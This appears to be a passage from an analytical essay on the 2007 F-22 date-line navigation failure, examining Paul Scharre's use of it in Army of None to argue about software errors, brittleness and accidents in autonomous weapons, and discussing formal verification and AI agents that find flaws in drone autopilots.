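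An Air Combat Command spokesman told IT World Canada that the fault was believed to be specific to the F-22, so the Air Force applied the patch to the whole fleet of 87. The work was apparently still under way in late February, according to a wire report that The Honolulu Advertiser later carried. Lockheed would not discuss the cost.

The quick patch is good evidence that the fault was easy to find and correct. A fault that affects every jet at a known place is about the easiest kind to investigate, because engineers can enter the same position into a laboratory unit and reproduce the failure. Correcting a wraparound error may take only one line of code.

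But the speed of the repair is weak evidence that anyone should have foreseen the fault. The engineers knew where to look only after 10 February. Until then they had 1.7 million lines of code and no particular reason to suspect this calculation. A better argument that they should have caught it is that longitude was already a well-known hazard.

Similar faults could have remained after the fast patch. To rule them out, engineers would have had to check every other calculation that used longitude, and neither Lockheed nor the Air Force has said whether they did. The squadron's return in May is somewhat reassuring, because the jets presumably crossed the line again in the other direction, and no report mentions trouble. New F-22 software still had stability problems years later. In 2015 DOT&E found that an update missed its target for time between avionics anomalies, and that pilots would probably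 have to restart subsystems during combat missions.

A senior officer said in late February that the Air Force did not plan any more testing in response to the failure. Col. Tom Bergeson, operations commander of the F-22s' wing at Langley, also told reporters then that "there is no substitute for flying something", according to a fuller copy of the wire report posted on an aviation forum by Midnight Mike (2007). Gen. Paul Hester had taken a similar view just after the failure, telling FlightGlobal that the purpose of the deployment was to learn how to deploy the F-22.

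The officer probably meant that the Air Force would run no special tests because of the February failure. He cannot have meant that all testing would stop, because DOT&E's report for 2007, *F-22A*, describes a round of operational tests that finished that August. The report does not mention the failure.

One ocean crossing exposed a fault that years of testing had missed, which supports Bergeson's point. But if the memo is right, a laboratory test with the real navigation unit was enough to reproduce the fault, so the testers had a substitute for flying that they could have used before the jets left Virginia.

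## Paul Scharre's argument from the incident

Scharre discusses the F-22s in only one paragraph of *Army of None*, but an important step of his argument depends on it. The book is about weapons that could choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Scharre fought in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon group that drafted American policy on such weapons. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025).

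The paragraph is in chapter 9, which is about how autonomous systems fail. In the chapter's main example, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the three men aboard. The F-22s appear later, under a heading that describes automation and complexity as "a double-edged sword".

### From lines of code to accidents

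Scharre argues that automation can make machines safer but needs more software. Long programs are harder to check, and even careful developers leave some errors in them. Testers cannot try every situation a complex system might meet, because there are too many combinations and because some situations don't occur to anyone beforehand. Some errors will therefore first appear in real use. In a weapon that acts on its own, such an error could kill people before anyone could intervene. Scharre uses the F-22 failure as an example of an error that got through testing and appeared in flight.

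To show how many errors a long program might contain, Scharre cites two sets of error rates. The industry average is 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. He gives line counts for the F-22, the F-35 and a modern luxury car. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, add the space shuttle, which had only about 500,000 lines. Multiplying the counts by the rates gives:

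| Software | Lines of code | Errors at 0.1–0.5 per 1,000 | Errors at 15–50 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 0.5 million | 50–250 | 7,500–25,000 |
| F-22 | 1.7 million | 170–850 | 25,500–85,000 |
| F-35 | 24 million | 2,400–12,000 | 360,000–1.2 million |
| Luxury car | 100 million | 10,000–50,000 | 1.5–5 million |

The lower range is fairer for the F-22 because the aircraft had been through years of testing. Lockheed's 231 open avionics problem reports in September 2003 fall within that range, although the company already knew about those problems.

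Counting lines of code is crude, but *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier judgement that no available measure predicts error rates better. Scharre's error rates are more doubtful. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 1993 programming handbook for a similar claim. If Scharre's rates come from the same handbook, they were 25 years old when his book came out.

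More importantly, an average doesn't show how many of the errors are dangerous. Only 25 of Lockheed's 231 reports were about stability. If the F-22's hidden errors had the same mix, which is a guess, the lower range would include roughly 20 to 90 that could bring a system down. The danger also depends on where the jet flies, since a longitude fault does no harm far from the 180th meridian.

Errors are not strictly inevitable either, but in most military software they are too expensive to remove. According to Horowitz and colleagues, NASA reduced the errors in the shuttle's software to zero, when even the best rate in the table would have left 50. This took teams of engineers a great deal of labour. The F-22's software was only about three and a half times as long as the shuttle's, so the same approach might have been possible, though expensive. The F-35's is 48 times as long as the shuttle's.

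### How accurate is the retelling?

Scharre writes that eight jets were crossing the date line when "all onboard computer systems crashed". That cannot be right, because the flight-control computers kept working. In the same sentence, he lists narrower losses of navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. His account almost certainly comes from Shepperd's CNN interview, which Horowitz and colleagues cite for the same facts. The count of eight jets and the mention of fuel systems both come from that broadcast, and Scharre's wording is close to Shepperd's "all systems dumped".

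Horowitz and colleagues drop the claim about all systems but keep the details about the eight jets and the fuel subsystems. Neither version mentions Lockheed's denial that the date line was to blame. The omission does little to weaken the argument, which requires only that a flight exposed an error that testing had missed. A clock fault that occurred near the line by coincidence would also support it.

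Other writers have made the story more dramatic, including two whom Albright quotes in *Technophobe*, a pilot's web page about software faults. Philip Koopman, a specialist in software safety, writes that about six jets lost everything except fly-by-wire and that the Air Force could have lost all six. He is right that fly-by-wire kept working, but the jets probably did not lose all communications. Matt Parker, who writes popular books about mathematics, suggests that the time jumped by a day and the jets shut everything down. A one-day jump is the least likely of the proposed causes. Parker does say that the Air Force had not confirmed what went wrong, a caution missing from Scharre's paragraph.

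Scharre also warns that combat "or even bad weather" could have led to the loss of the aircraft. The concern about combat is stronger, because tankers normally stay well away from the enemy, so a pilot who lost navigation over hostile territory might have nobody to follow.

### Complexity or brittleness?

Earlier in the chapter, Scharre discusses brittleness, a system's tendency to work well in expected conditions and fail abruptly outside them. His example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One of the champions wrongly answered "the 20s" to a question about a decade, and Watson then gave the same answer. Watson was working as designed. Its programmers didn't think this would happen, so they hadn't made it take account of opponents' wrong answers.

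Scharre's F-22 paragraph is mainly about complexity, which is a different problem from brittleness. A shorter program usually contains fewer errors, but it can be just as brittle.

The 2007 failure fits neither idea perfectly. Subtracting one longitude from another takes one line of code, and a programmer could make the same mistake in a ten-line program. Complexity probably made the mistake harder to find, and the shared computers helped its effects spread. The failure does look brittle, since the jets worked well until they abruptly lost several systems. But flying across the Pacific was well within the F-22's intended use. The F-22's programmers had probably meant to handle this situation and made a mistake, whereas Watson's programmers had left a situation out.

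Scharre's remedy for brittleness would work in both cases, because people can allow for a weakness if they know where it is. The squadron could have waited in Hawaii for the patch if it had known about the longitude fault, but the pilots had no warning.

In two later interviews, Scharre spoke about brittleness rather than lines of code. In the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, he said that even advanced AI systems struggle with novelty. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, he said this applies both to systems that follow written rules and to those that learn from data, which tend to fail badly in situations their rules or training data don't cover. His main concern was that people see a machine do one task well and assume it can do a closely related one. The F-22 pilots had good reason to assume this, since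 they had just flown the same jets to Hawaii.

Some of the book's description of AI is out of date. In 2018 Scharre wrote that programs could identify objects in images but could not put them together to understand the wider situation. Language models can now do much of this. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that such a model might judge a false nuclear alarm as well as a human officer, Scharre replied that it might, but that the question was how reliably it would do so.

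### A piloted jet as evidence about autonomous weapons

The F-22 is an imperfect comparison for autonomous weapons, mainly because it had a pilot. Its software, which people wrote line by line, is a smaller difficulty, because the Patriot, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles, also followed rules that people had written years earlier. Horowitz and colleagues say they generally mean rule-based systems when they write about autonomy. The comparison is weaker for systems that learn from data. Lockheed could correct the F-22's code within days, but an error in a neural network usually can't be fixed by correcting a single line.

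The F-22s lost functions, and a jet without navigation mainly endangers its own pilot. Scharre stresses that in the Patriot accidents the equipment did not break. It tracked and fired at the wrong targets. The particular danger of an autonomous weapon is that it may keep acting on bad information, which the F-22s did not do over the Pacific.

A longitude error could cause either kind of failure. A weapon might be allowed to attack only inside a strip running from 179° east, across the 180th meridian, to 179° west. If its program tests whether a target's longitude is above 179 and below −179, no target can pass, and the weapon never fires. A programmer might try to fix the test by putting the smaller number first, so that it accepts any longitude between −179 and 179. The weapon could then attack anywhere on Earth except inside the strip.

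The Patriot itself is a closer real case. Bernardi and colleagues describe how a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The software counted time in tenths of a second, and a small rounding error grew for as long as the system ran. After more than 100 hours, the system's clock was wrong by about a third of a second, enough to misplace the Scud by several hundred metres. Like the F-22's software, the Patriot's had worked until people used it in a way that exposed the error. The Army had already modified the software, but the new version had not reached the battery.

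Scharre concedes that anyone could have anticipated the date line, but he writes that testing missed its interaction with the software. If the anonymous memo is genuine, the first laboratory tests support this claim, but the one that reproduced the fault weakens the case for inevitability. Scharre quotes a 2015 Air Force report's warning that autonomous software has too many possible states to test them all. The 180th meridian is a poor example of that problem because it is a single value of one variable, longitude.

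The F-22 failure was also probably not a normal accident, a term Scharre borrows from Charles Perrow and applies to the Patriot shootings. His textbook example is the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal caused the pumps that cooled the reactor to shut down. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator light failed. Operators could have managed any one of these faults alone, whereas a single coding error was probably enough to cause the F-22 failure.

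Tight coupling, the other ingredient of a normal accident, is easier to find within each F-22, where a navigation fault quickly affected communications, than in the group of aircraft, which was loosely coupled. The opening failures at Three Mile Island took 13 seconds, while the F-22 pilots had hours of flying time and tankers to follow. John Borrie, a United Nations disarmament researcher whom Scharre interviewed, expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled. If so, they would have much less room for recovery than the F-22s had.

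Scharre opens chapter 10 with the opposing view that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then began SUBSAFE, a programme that repeatedly checks every safety-critical part, and over the next half-century it lost no submarine certified under the programme. SUBSAFE and the shuttle suggest that a determined organisation can prevent most such failures. Horowitz and colleagues are less hopeful about militaries in general, which have to weigh safety against performance while competing with rivals.

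The return to Hawaii supports a point that William Kennedy makes in chapter 9. Kennedy, who spent decades on nuclear missile submarines and in reactor safety, told Scharre that automation may be more reliable than people in emergencies that designers have planned for, but that people are there to handle the ones nobody planned for. The F-22's software could not correct its own failure, but the pilots could still look out of the cockpit and follow a tanker.

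The F-22s were an easy case for human rescue, though. The failure was obvious, nobody had to respond within seconds, and the tankers' navigation worked. The Patriot crews were also in control of their systems, but they trusted incorrect information from their equipment. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 misunderstood what their airliner was doing after its speed sensors froze. It had been flying normally, but they stalled it and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that AI weapons remain risky even when a person is involved in the decision.

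### New ways to find faults

Scharre wrote that no amount of testing can rule out surprises. That is still true, but engineers do not have to rely on testing alone. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Bernardi and colleagues report that this has exposed errors in heavily used software. Engineers at Amazon found a bug in the company's DynamoDB database that had survived design reviews, code reviews and testing.

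For the F-22, the property could have been simply that the calculated change in longitude between two readings never exceeds 180° in either direction. Plain subtraction violates this for pairs such as −179.99° and +179.99°, so an attempt to prove the property would have revealed the problem without anyone flying to the meridian or simulating the flight.

Proof also has limits. No automatic tool can settle every question about every program, as mathematicians showed by the 1950s, so engineers have to choose narrower questions. They also have to think of the right property to prove. Boeing's Starliner capsule missed its planned orbit in 2019 because it had copied the time from its rocket too early, which left its clock 11 hours ahead. The written requirements did not include waiting for the final countdown, so a proof that the software met them would not have caught the mistake.

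AI can now do some of the searching for software flaws. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source drone autopilots. Such flaws are hard to find because the software often keeps running but does the wrong thing. One flaw appears when an operator changes the drone's home altitude during a flight. The drone keeps flying towards its old target height but uses the new one to check whether it has arrived, so it circles indefinitely. A wraparound error can create a similar mismatch between two versions of a position.

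One agent studied the code and proposed 428 possible flaws. The system set aside 235 because they depended on hardware that the simulator did not include, such as camera mounts. A second agent wrote simulator tests for the other 193, and a third read the flight logs and rejected 46. Human experts then rejected 40 more. After removing two duplicates, Liang and colleagues were left with 105 real, previously unreported flaws. More than half were mistakes in handling commands, including some in which the software converted or shortened a number before checking it.

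This result supports Scharre's claim that widely used flight software still contains errors that testing has missed. It also makes such errors less likely to go undetected until a flight.

The agents needed careful preparation. In a preliminary trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found the altitude flaw every time Liang and colleagues gave it only the relevant code, but never when they gave it the full source files. A newer model might need less help. The missing hardware is a harder problem, because it left more than half of the proposed flaws untested. If the memo is right, the F-22's laboratories missed the longitude fault for much the same reason.
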